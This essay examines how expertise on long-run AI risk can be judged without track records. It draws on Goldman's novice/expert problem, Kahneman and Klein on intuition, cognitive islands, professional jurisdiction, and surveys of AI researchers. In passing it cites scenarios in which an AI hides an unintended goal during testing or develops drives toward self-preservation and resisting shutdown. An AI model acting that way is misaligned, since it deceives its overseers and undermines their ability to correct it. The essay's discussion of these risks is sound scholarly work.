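# Who gets recognised as an expert in AI risk when outcomes lie decades away

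## What is an expert, and why do distant outcomes make one hard to identify?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause harm on a large scale, up to human extinction. Governments, courts, companies and charities want advice about it, and many people offer it. A surgeon who claims to be good at hip replacements can point to patients who walk. People who advise on AI risk can't show a similar record of being right about the worst outcomes, such as human extinction by 2100, because it is too early to know whether those outcomes will happen.

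Four groups still claim expertise. Machine-learning researchers design and train AI systems, and claim to understand from that work how the systems might fail. Ethicists, many of them trained in philosophy, claim skill in working out which harms matter and what people ought to do about them. Forecasters estimate the probability of future events, and base their claim on how accurately they have predicted events whose outcomes are now known. Auditors check AI systems, and the companies behind them, against specifications, regulations or ethical principles, according to *Auditing of AI* (2024). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that they consult specialists in subjects as different as cybersecurity and bioweapons.

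### Recognition and competence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one. On his account, an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than the great majority of people, and can use that knowledge to answer new questions. The expert must also meet a vague minimum standard, so doing slightly better than a badly misinformed public is not enough. A reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, rightly or wrongly.

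Goldman also distinguishes a field's primary questions, the ones its researchers most want to answer, from secondary questions about the existing evidence and what prominent people make of it. Someone can have read every paper on AI risk, know who disagrees with whom and why, and still be wrong about the primary question of whether catastrophe is coming. Goldman accepts that such a person is an expert in a weak sense. This matters because an outsider can find out fairly easily whether someone knows the literature on AI risk, but nobody can yet check their answer to the primary question.

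Societies have several ways of deciding whom to recognise, and people often confuse them. A credential is any sign that someone offers as evidence of competence, such as the culinary diploma in a cook's job application. Certification is a body's formal statement that a person meets its standard. People without it may still do the work, so a gym that hires an uncertified personal trainer breaks no law. Licensing reserves work, such as prescribing medicines, for approved people. Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues (2011), in *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries*, found only seven countries in those regions that had so far allowed nurses to prescribe. Accreditation applies to organisations that certify, test or audit, as when a national body inspects and approves a laboratory that tests drinking water.

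Validation is evidence that a method, or the people using it, gets right answers more often than a stated alternative. A school validates its entrance exam by checking whether the exam predicts pupils' later marks better than, for example, their previous marks do.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) recounts how Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in an Israeli army research unit in the 1950s. After field tests and a personal interview, the assessor felt strongly that he knew each candidate and how the candidate would do in combat. Statistics from the officer school then showed that the assessments had negligible validity, but the feeling persisted. Kahneman later named it the illusion of validity. No equivalent statistics exist for AI risk, so an assessor with the same illusion would never learn that their assessments were inaccurate.

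### Two conditions for trusting a judgement

Kahneman, who had long studied flawed intuitions, and Klein, who had studied fire commanders whose snap decisions were very good, expected to disagree about expertise but found that they mostly agreed. They describe skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up a pattern from memory and the pattern supplies the answer. They conclude that this requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens next, and the person must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

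Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could spot infants with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first they could not say how, but researchers who questioned them closely found cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock picking does not meet the regularity condition, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have moved the price.

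Long-run AI risk fails the feedback condition, because nobody has been able to judge the risk in many cases and then see the outcomes. It is less clear whether it also fails the regularity condition. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts in what they call a zero-validity environment, largely because of a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which highly educated experts did no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. AI risk depends partly on this kind of politics, including what governments and companies will do under pressure. It also depends on how trained systems behave, which may be quite regular. But people cannot develop a skill from regularities they have had no chance to learn, so the lack of feedback is enough to reject the claim to trained intuition.

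Some forecasters dispute that the outcomes are decades away and expect decisive developments within a few years. If they are right, feedback will come sooner, but it will still come only once for the largest outcome, so nobody can practise predicting it.

Worse, people can learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century physician who had frequent hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, without washing hands in between, and so spread the disease as predicted. Warnings about AI could mislead in the opposite direction. If a warning prompts people to take precautions that work, the harm doesn't happen, and the person who gave the warning seems to have been wrong.

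Much of the work on AI risk consists of explicit argument, but the doubts about intuition still apply to it, because the arguments nearly always reach a step where somebody has to judge how likely something is. Only the valid deductions in those arguments escape the doubts. In other fields with weak cues, a statistical formula can replace the human judgement. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, in which formulas beat human judges in 63, roughly tied with them in 65 and lost in 8. But they also note that building such a formula requires, among other things, a measurable outcome and a body of similar cases, and no such body of cases exists for human extinction.

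Asking experts how sure they are does not help either, because confidence carries over from one task to the next even when skill does not. People who are skilled at some tasks get asked to perform others. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise, and think it is normal among professionals. Financial auditors, for example, may be good with hard data such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Both the professionals and the people watching them have trouble telling where the skill stops.

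### What a layperson can go on

Suppose, then, that a minister has to choose between two advisers who disagree about AI risk, and cannot assess the question independently. Goldman considers exactly this predicament and lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

- the arguments the two experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who judge experts, including the appraisals that lie behind formal credentials
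- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' past track records

Goldman thinks the track record may be the best of these. Judging someone's past answers seems to require knowing the right ones, and a layperson who can't tell whether a statement is true when it is made may be able to tell later. Goldman's example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could not say whether the prediction was correct, but anyone in the street in Santa Fe will be able to on the day. A person who repeatedly says things that nobody else can check at the time, and that later turn out to be true, must have some special way of knowing.

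People trust astronomers to predict an eclipse that is further off than most of the dates in debates about AI, because astronomers have correctly predicted so many earlier ones. Experts in AI risk are harder to identify because there are no comparable past outcomes against which to check their predictions, not simply because the outcomes are distant.

A single outcome can do little to show whose forecast was better. One forecaster gives a 3% probability to AI causing human extinction by 2100, and another gives 0.38% (both figures come from a real forecasting tournament). A layperson initially considers the two numbers equally likely to be right. Once the outcome is known, the layperson divides the probability that one forecaster gave it by the probability that the other gave it. Multiplying the starting odds by this likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

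If humanity survives, the likelihood ratio for the gloomier forecaster over the other is 0.97/0.9962, or about 0.97, which moves even odds to roughly 49:51. After waiting three quarters of a century, a layperson would have learned almost nothing about whom to believe. If humanity does not survive, the ratio is 0.03/0.0038, or about 8. That would be quite good evidence for the gloomier forecaster, but nobody would be left to use it.

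If one weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain each day and another gives 30%, four wet days in a row are enough to shift the odds to about 30 to 1 in favour of the first. To reach even 20 to 1 between the two extinction forecasters, the layperson would need to see more than 110 independent worlds survive. The disagreement matters because a risk eight times as large could justify very different policies.

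Of the other four kinds of evidence, credentials lose the most value when there is no track record. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement between experts, in which an established authority certifies trainees once they have mastered the methods it thinks fundamental and accepted what it takes to be the basic facts. That certification is useful if the authority is competent, which Goldman establishes through track records. Laypeople verify a few experts directly, and can then extend some trust to the people those experts train or vouch for. Without those verified experts, a credential shows only that its holder agrees with whoever issued it. Credential inflation, in which employers ask for more credentials as more people acquire them, adds certifications without linking them to a verified expert. Goldman points to the psychologist Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions,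 where credentials abounded but expertise was very much in doubt. A doctorate in machine learning has a firmer basis, because outsiders can check that the field's systems work. But working systems are evidence of expertise in building AI, and the minister's question is about what AI will do to the world.

Agreement among experts is more complicated, and people lean on it heavily, so the details are worth having. It seems natural that two experts who believe a claim should count for more than one. Goldman shows that they may not. Call the claim H and the experts X and Y. The evidence from their joint belief has a likelihood ratio that splits into two fractions:

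P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

multiplied by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

Suppose X would accept a hypothesis H with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. X's acceptance then doubles the odds of H. If X's loyal student Y agrees with X 90% of the time, whether X is right or wrong, Y's agreement leaves the odds unchanged, because the ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1. A hundred such students would add nothing either. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is less likely to agree when X is wrong. If Y agrees 90% of the time when X is right but only 45% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement doubles the odds again.

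When a second expert agrees with a first in a field with results, a layperson can check whether the second caught the first's past mistakes. When the outcomes are still to come, the layperson can only ask how the second expert arrived at the view. That expert may have run separate experiments, or listened to the first's reasons and tried hard to refute them without success, and this is still useful to know. But Goldman warns that people who work in the same field very commonly take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same third parties, so counting the AI researchers or safety researchers who hold a view may greatly overstate the number of independent opinions.

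Experts' arguments can still help a layperson identify an expert when outcomes are distant, but they are a less reliable guide. A layperson can seldom check the premises of a technical argument, or how strongly they support the conclusion, but can watch how experts respond to each other's objections. If one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, this is some evidence that the first knows the subject better. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority. Quick, polished answers are much weaker evidence, because people can be coached to give them. In most fields, one can occasionally check whether the people who win the arguments also turn out to be right. Nobody can do this for the long-run outcomes of AI, so there is a real danger of recognising people as experts just because they debate well.

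Evidence about experts' interests remains the most usable when outcomes are distant, because it doesn't depend on them. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A minister can find out who pays an adviser without understanding the science. But this evidence can only give the minister reasons to trust someone less. Companies that build AI have products to sell, and people who warn about AI often draw salaries from funders who share their worries. A minister who discounts both still won't know which is right. Goldman also raises the possibility that a whole research community habitually exaggerates the strength of its evidence to attract funding, which outsiders would find very hard to detect.

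Goldman concludes that the layperson's position is "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". Some later writers are more pessimistic. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) accepts that laypeople have little hope of settling a technical dispute themselves, and doubts that comparing rival experts will reliably give them a better-justified belief. Goldman's milder conclusion relies on experts' track records, which are missing for AI risk.

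### Cognitive islands

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen asks in which fields outsiders have the least evidence for judging who is an expert. Some fields produce results that an ordinary adult can judge. Planes rarely crash, so people who know nothing about aeronautical engineering have good reason to trust the profession, including its licences and peer review. Nguyen calls other fields subtle, meaning that it takes expertise to tell good work from bad. Outsiders can still have reason to trust a subtle field when a field whose results they can judge relies on it. Hardly anyone can assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and their reactors work.

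A cognitive island is a subtle field with no such neighbour, where only an expert can recognise another expert. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely examples. If morality is one, that is a problem for the ethicists, because only people with sound moral judgement could confirm the expertise they claim.

Whether AI risk as a whole is an island is debatable. Its neighbouring fields have visible results, since the researchers' systems work and the forecasters' short-range predictions get scored. But it is doubtful whether those successes support conclusions about catastrophe in the way that running reactors support particle physics. There is also a test whose result anybody could read, but it arrives too late to help anyone choose an adviser. Nguyen uses the term "cognitive swamps" for near-islands, where the tests and links exist but are so difficult or obscure that the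 field works like an island for a time. The suggested example is high finance before the mortgage crash. Even if AI risk isn't a true island, it looks to me too close to that case for the distinction to be reassuring.

The practical consequences are much the same either way. Nguyen argues that expert advice can still be useful on an island. Someone with partial knowledge can notice that a colleague keeps making arguments that are, on reflection, better than their own, and reasonably conclude that the colleague knows more. But an island cannot have what Nguyen calls a public licence, a way of picking out and ranking experts that all sides accept. People who start from different views will rank the experts differently, with no neutral test to settle the disagreement.

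They may also drift further apart. A person with poor judgement picks poor advisers, the advisers confirm the judgement, and the person grows more confident. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it requires no laziness or bad faith. A funder who finds the case for catastrophe convincing might rate the people who argue for it as the clearest thinkers in the field, and fund them to advise on whom to fund next. A sceptical funder could do the same with sceptics, and both would sincerely believe they had picked the best people.

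### Who gets the work

If competence is this hard to establish, something else must decide who advises governments and companies. The sociologist Andrew Abbott (1986) offers a theory in *Jurisdictional Conflicts*. Earlier scholars had mostly studied how professions organise themselves. Abbott argued that control of work matters more, and that competition between professions for work determines their history. His evidence came from complaints about unqualified legal practice, which showed that American lawyers were mainly defending their work against corporations, and English lawyers against the state.

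Abbott calls a profession's link to its work jurisdiction. According to *Muscling in and Making Space* (2025), a group typically bases its claim on specialised knowledge that allows it to "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it". Groups press their claims in law, in the workplace and before public opinion, but few win outright. Kroezen and colleagues, who apply the theory to which health workers may prescribe medicines, set out how such contests end. A profession may take full jurisdiction, as doctors long had over prescribing. It may instead accept subordination and work under another profession's control. Schönfelder and Nilsen (2016) report in *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix* that Abbott saw nursing as the product of a lost power struggle with medicine. Two professions may also divide the labour, so that a doctor makes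 the diagnosis and a nurse then prescribes in consultation with the doctor. The weakest settlement is an advisory role, which gives one profession the right to interpret, or partly modify, what another does within its own jurisdiction. Abbott also allows for settlements in which one profession controls the knowledge while others do the work, or in which professions divide up the clients.

None of these settlements requires anyone to show that the winner's judgements are better. Kroezen and colleagues compared nurses' prescribing rights across countries, and the more extensive rights appeared to result from a push for efficiency. Efficiency is a sensible reason to let nurses prescribe, but it concerns cost and staffing. Under similar pressure, work on AI risk could go to whichever group is cheapest or quickest to hire.

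The same settlements are open to the four groups. An ethicist whom a company consults but who cannot block a product has an advisory role. Auditors who may run only the tests that developers have designed have a subordinate role, and a law requiring an independent audit before release would move them towards a division of labour. No group seems close to full jurisdiction. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) observed that AI development was not a unified profession with a long history and shared aims, that the information professions had no sanction equivalent to revoking a doctor's licence, and that proposals to license computing professionals had won little support.

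## Does knowing how to build AI qualify someone to judge its risks?

Machine-learning researchers make AI systems, so it is natural to think they know best what the systems might do. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey for the research group AI Impacts, argue that these researchers are among the people best placed to make educated guesses about the technology's future because they know it and have watched it progress.

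Most accounts of an AI catastrophe include a technical step, such as a system learning a goal its designers never intended and concealing it during testing. Philosophers and officials can describe this step, but people who have trained AI systems are better placed to judge how often training goes wrong in this way and how hard it is to notice. People inside the leading companies also work with models that nobody outside those companies has seen.

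Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, and then resigned. In September 2026, Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. An insider like Coxon is very well placed to report what colleagues believe, but such testimony doesn't show that the colleagues are right.

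### Equally qualified, and opposed

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI. They disagree about AI's risks, which suggests that skill at building AI is not enough to judge them. Hinton and Bengio co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) and argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. LeCun thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe, known in slang as "P(doom)", is effectively zero, according to Field (2025) in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field puts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate at the other extreme, 99%.

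In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find exactly where such people disagree. They used language models to break the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises, then sorted these into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers.

LeCun argues that an AI system that tries to manipulate people will have to get past their own AI assistants, which will be at least as clever and will work like spam filters. He adds that new technologies have prompted countermeasures throughout history, and that breakthroughs in AI will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. He concludes that people can manage the risks by developing AI gradually. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that permanent control of a superintelligent system would require extremely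 complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more. Nobody has ever achieved that, the system would be modifying itself in the meantime, and an existential failure allows no second attempt.

Koçak and colleagues found that the two sides agree about the current state of the technology and that both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Most of the podcast's disagreements about existential risk followed this pattern, though the details deserve some caution because the language models had to infer premises that speakers left unstated. Building AI gives someone knowledge of current systems, which the two sides already agree about. Whether countermeasures keep pace with attacks, or whether a company can keep a technical lead, is as much a question for historians and economists as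 for engineers.

The dispute depends so much on forecasts that it matters whether AI researchers are good at them. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and some of the answers support this warning. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked the same about every *occupation*, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording.

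The form of the question also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed years and asked how likely machines were to outperform people at every task by then. Those answers put a 50% chance 34 years away. The other half were given fixed probabilities and asked for the years, and their answers put a 50% chance only 17 years away. The answers differed this much even though the question was about the researchers' own technology, where their advantage over outsiders should have been greatest.

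### One sentence and many signatures

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and many other prominent AI scientists signed it.

The sentence contains no argument, probability or date, so readers can assess little except the list of names. The signatures therefore came to serve as credentials. Field, for example, opens the survey's abstract by citing the statement as evidence that leading laboratories and scientists take the danger seriously. Signing can also benefit the signatory, because journalists and officials learn of an eminent scientist they can ask about extinction.

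The philosopher Huw Price defends this use of scientific standing in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). Price objects that the journal *Nature*, which had dismissed the worry about extinction, could not have assembled expertise comparable to that of the scientists raising the alarm. Price grants that there are major figures on both sides, but doesn't think they cancel out. Dismissing the risk of extinction requires near certainty that it won't happen, while taking it seriously requires only a credible case. On this view, a warning from Hinton counts for more than reassurance from LeCun, even if they are equally expert.

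Price's argument is a good reason to investigate the danger, but it helps much less in deciding how large the danger is or how much to spend on it. It would also apply to any alarming statement that enough eminent people were willing to sign. A list of signatures doesn't show how many people declined, and someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign as sincerely as someone who puts it at 50%. Goldman's warning about counting how many experts agree applies too, since people who sign partly because Hinton has signed add little independent evidence.

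### Who counts as an "AI expert"?

Researchers have long been unsure whom to approach when surveying experts on AI. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to four separate groups of experts in 2012 and 2013.

More recent surveys define experts quite differently. Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published at leading AI venues, and Pew Research Center (2025) chose authors and presenters at AI conferences. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London took names from an online repository of research papers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) at MIT assembled a panel of people who work on AI's harms.

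| Survey | Who counted as an expert | Replies | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues (AI Impacts) | Authors of 2022 papers at six leading AI venues | 2,778 (15% of those contacted) | Median chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| Pew Research Center | US-based authors or presenters at AI conferences in 2023 or 2024 | 1,013 | 15% more concerned than excited about AI, against 51% of US adults |
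| Field | People with a year's work in machine learning or a peer-reviewed paper | 111 (10%) | 77% think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43% think those risks are overstated |
| O'Donovan and colleagues (University College London) | Authors of AI papers posted online from 2020 to early 2024 | 4,260 analysed (7.6% response) | 3.4% name existential risk as their greatest worry |
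| Saeri and colleagues (MIT) | People with two years in a relevant research, safety or policy role, or three contributions on AI governance and risk | 272 | At least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from each of 18 out of 24 risks |

The five answers in the last column are not all to the same question. The MIT panel's "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. Harm on that scale would be terrible but far short of extinction.

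The University College London team asked respondents to say in their own words what one thing worried them most about AI. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). O'Donovan and colleagues prefer this approach to that of AI Impacts. They criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and for asking about extinction in a way that excluded other ways of thinking about risk.

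The criticism is partly fair, but their figure of 3.4% for existential risk is easy to misread. Someone can think there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The team also counted answers about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. With existential risk, these add up to at most 10.4%, since one answer could fall into several categories. That is still a minority, but it is about as large as the share for the leading worry.

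Isolating the effect of how experts are defined requires comparing different people's answers to the same question. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers from six venues, up from two AI conferences in their previous survey, and where they checked, the change made little difference to the answers. University and industry researchers gave the same median estimate for extinction, 5%. So among people who publish on AI, the choice of whom to ask doesn't seem to matter much.

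The result of a survey depends heavily on whether the sample includes people who have chosen to work on the risks. Field asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The organiser of a panel split equally between academics and safety researchers, which would average 2.42, could report that experts reject the statement, while the organiser of a panel of academics alone would report that experts lean slightly towards accepting it.

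The MIT panel was bound to draw heavily on people who work on risk. The team invited 826 people, either directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 took part. The other 109 members came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks. Members rated only the risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more concerned than other experts, and that their panel consists of risk specialists with no record of accurate forecasting.

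Low response rates can also bias a survey of experts, even when it defines "expert" broadly. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this by paying respondents $50 and describing the survey only vaguely, and they found no large bias when they checked. Pew Research Center did not weight its experts' answers because nobody knows the make-up of the population of AI experts.

Opinion may also have moved since these surveys. In late 2023, 35% of the AI Impacts respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The questions differ, so the size of any shift is uncertain.

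### Does knowledge bring concern, or concern bring knowledge?

Field wanted to know why AI researchers disagree about AI risk, and suspected that many had never encountered the arguments that AI is dangerous. Field sent the survey to 1,090 people. Most had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the rest included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and members of ERA:AI, a fellowship in Cambridge. Field ran the survey during that fellowship, which also funded it. The 111 people who replied rated their familiarity with four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, and their agreement with nine statements. They then read a short passage and rated the statements again.

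Many did not know the safety concepts. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue human values reliably. The share was 58% for scalable oversight, or ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. It was 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent systems tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals.

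Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Since 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, the other 37% knew at least a little about it, and the share who had heard of it must be higher still. Many of the experts were unfamiliar with the concept, but fewer than the abstract's figure implies.

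Not knowing a term may also prove little about whether someone understands the idea. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the textbook name for fitting a model by reducing its average error on the training data, though many of them had probably done it. Likewise, an engineer could have thought hard about whether an advanced system would resist being switched off without having heard the phrase "instrumental convergence". In the survey, 51% of respondents agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the phrase describes.

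People who knew the safety concepts tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. People more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to be less convinced that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

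The comparison between professions is based on very few people. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of respondents, and most of them came from one fellowship. The published percentages fit a total of 86 respondents rather than 111, which would mean 8 safety researchers and 14 people working in industry. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people's answers. The gap between their averages and the academics' is too large to be chance alone, but seven people, mostly from one programme, can't represent a field. The difference between industry and academia is small enough to be chance.

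The two main opinions in the survey are also compatible, since someone can think that the danger is real and that its loudest advocates exaggerate it. In the survey, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both, assuming the same people answered both questions.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. If so, learning the arguments should make people more concerned. Alternatively, people who are already worried may read about AI safety, while people who find the idea silly do not. Either explanation would produce the same correlation between knowing the literature and being concerned.

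Because Field assigned the passages at random, the reading exercise was a small test of whether reading about AI risk changes people's opinions. Some people read a warning about AI by Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook. Others read Bill Joy on the dangers of new technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the passages had any effect. This is weak evidence that learning doesn't matter, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, and reading an extract for a few minutes teaches much less than studying a literature.

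Grace and colleagues found a similar correlation in their much larger sample. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction risk of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. They point out that thinking more should improve someone's predictions, but also that people may think more about a subject because it worries them. (They also print a much bigger difference, in which 71% of the first group and 34% of the second gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. That can't be right if both groups' median for such an outcome is 5%, as another of their tables has it.)

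*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard event, gives clearer evidence of self-selection. Before the event began, the median attendee already put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at around 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers on a very similar question. All 17 safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, but they disagreed about a good deal, including whether a takeover by misaligned AI was the right thing to fear.

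Learning about the subject may also make people more concerned. To separate this effect from self-selection, researchers would have to follow people from before they study the subject until afterwards, and ideally choose at random who studies it. Repeated surveys of the same experts, such as the LEAP panel, track people over time but don't randomly assign who studies the subject. Until someone runs such a study, the specialists' greater concern is weaker evidence of danger than it appears. If only worried people join the field, its members will be worried whether or not AI is safe, so by Goldman's reasoning their worry adds no evidence.

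### Trespassing

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne coined the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts in one field passing judgement in another where they lack the necessary evidence or skills. In a well-known case, Linus Pauling, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. The danger is greatest with what Ballantyne calls hybridised questions, which need evidence and skills from two or more fields, as questions about AI risk do.

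*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) applies the idea to AI researchers who make pronouncements about safety. On this view, they should compare their evidence and skills with those of safety specialists and adjust their confidence accordingly. Yampolskiy made the charge more bluntly in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), complaining that many commentators seemed completely unaware of the literature on AI risk. Field quotes him as saying that AI researchers tend to be experts in one branch, such as computer vision, and that a software developer is not necessarily an expert in cybersecurity.

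This is a fair point about Nobel and Turing laureates on both sides. But Yampolskiy also defines "AI risk denial" as unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk", and the surveys show no such consensus. In Field's survey, 43% of respondents called catastrophic risks overstated, so Yampolskiy is assuming what the two sides are arguing about.

In the AI Impacts survey, 55% of AI researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks are due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. The safety researchers in Field's study were slightly less familiar than their colleagues with the harder machine-learning concepts. If the dispute depends on how companies, governments and attackers will behave, safety researchers make claims about politics and economics, outside their own field, as often as LeCun does.

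The charge of trespassing holds only if someone else has the competence that the trespasser lacks. We can say that Pauling was trespassing because cancer specialists ran trials. Safety researchers know their own literature better than outsiders do, which makes them experts in Goldman's weak sense, but no results yet show that their judgements about catastrophe are more accurate. On the sceptical side, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any rigorous scholarly work, since critics such as Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell have mostly replied in talks, interviews and posts. That may be because people seldom write long papers about dangers they consider imaginary, but it leaves outsiders with less to examine.

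The most sensible lesson from Ballantyne is that someone who answers a hybrid question should say which parts they are competent to judge. It doesn't follow that only insiders may speak. The 2023 survey of scepticism also criticises gatekeeping, arguing that programmers have blind spots that have already caused harm and that people who can't code can easily understand many of AI's effects.

### The certainty trough

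When the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, he found that the people who made the systems were less certain of their accuracy than the people who relied on them. The makers knew how messy the evidence was, while the users were committed to the systems but had not produced the evidence themselves. People hostile to the whole enterprise were also uncertain. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because uncertainty dips among the committed users, who are further from the work than the makers but closer than the opponents.

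If the same is true of AI, we should distrust confident executives, investors and commentators more than hesitant engineers. O'Donovan and colleagues say their results support this, because researchers close to the technology have more varied and complicated hopes and fears than the public debate suggests.

Their evidence is thin, though. Members of a group could worry about fifty different things and each still be quite certain. The survey did not measure how close respondents were to building advanced systems, or how sure they were. It does allow a comparison with the public on whether companies should be free to train AI on publicly available material, where 5% of researchers answered "don't know", against 25% of the British public. That question is about policy rather than how the technology works, but the answers don't show that makers are less certain than the public.

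The AI Impacts survey fits MacKenzie's idea rather better, since 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad long-run outcomes. But the survey has no comparison group of managers or investors, so it is unclear whether people one step removed would have been surer, and the most famous makers of AI are not noticeably hesitant.

It is also unclear who is closest to the risks of AI. MacKenzie's engineers worked directly on missile accuracy, which was what people wanted to know about. A researcher who trains language models has direct experience of training, but is at least one step removed from what happens in a terrorist's laboratory or a cabinet meeting, and may be too confident about both.

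### Who gains from the warning?

AI builders have financial reasons to play down the risks. Regulation could cost their employers a great deal, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say the public worries too much. Builders may also have financial reasons to exaggerate the risks. Saying that a technology could end the world makes it sound powerful, which can attract investors, and strict rules may hurt small competitors more than large companies.

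Coxon anticipated the second suspicion, insisting that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives tone it down for the press. Coxon's resignation makes this easier to believe, because giving up a good job is strong evidence of sincerity. Hinton also resigned, leaving Google out of concern about the potentially devastating impact of its AI. But their sincerity doesn't show that they are right about the risks.

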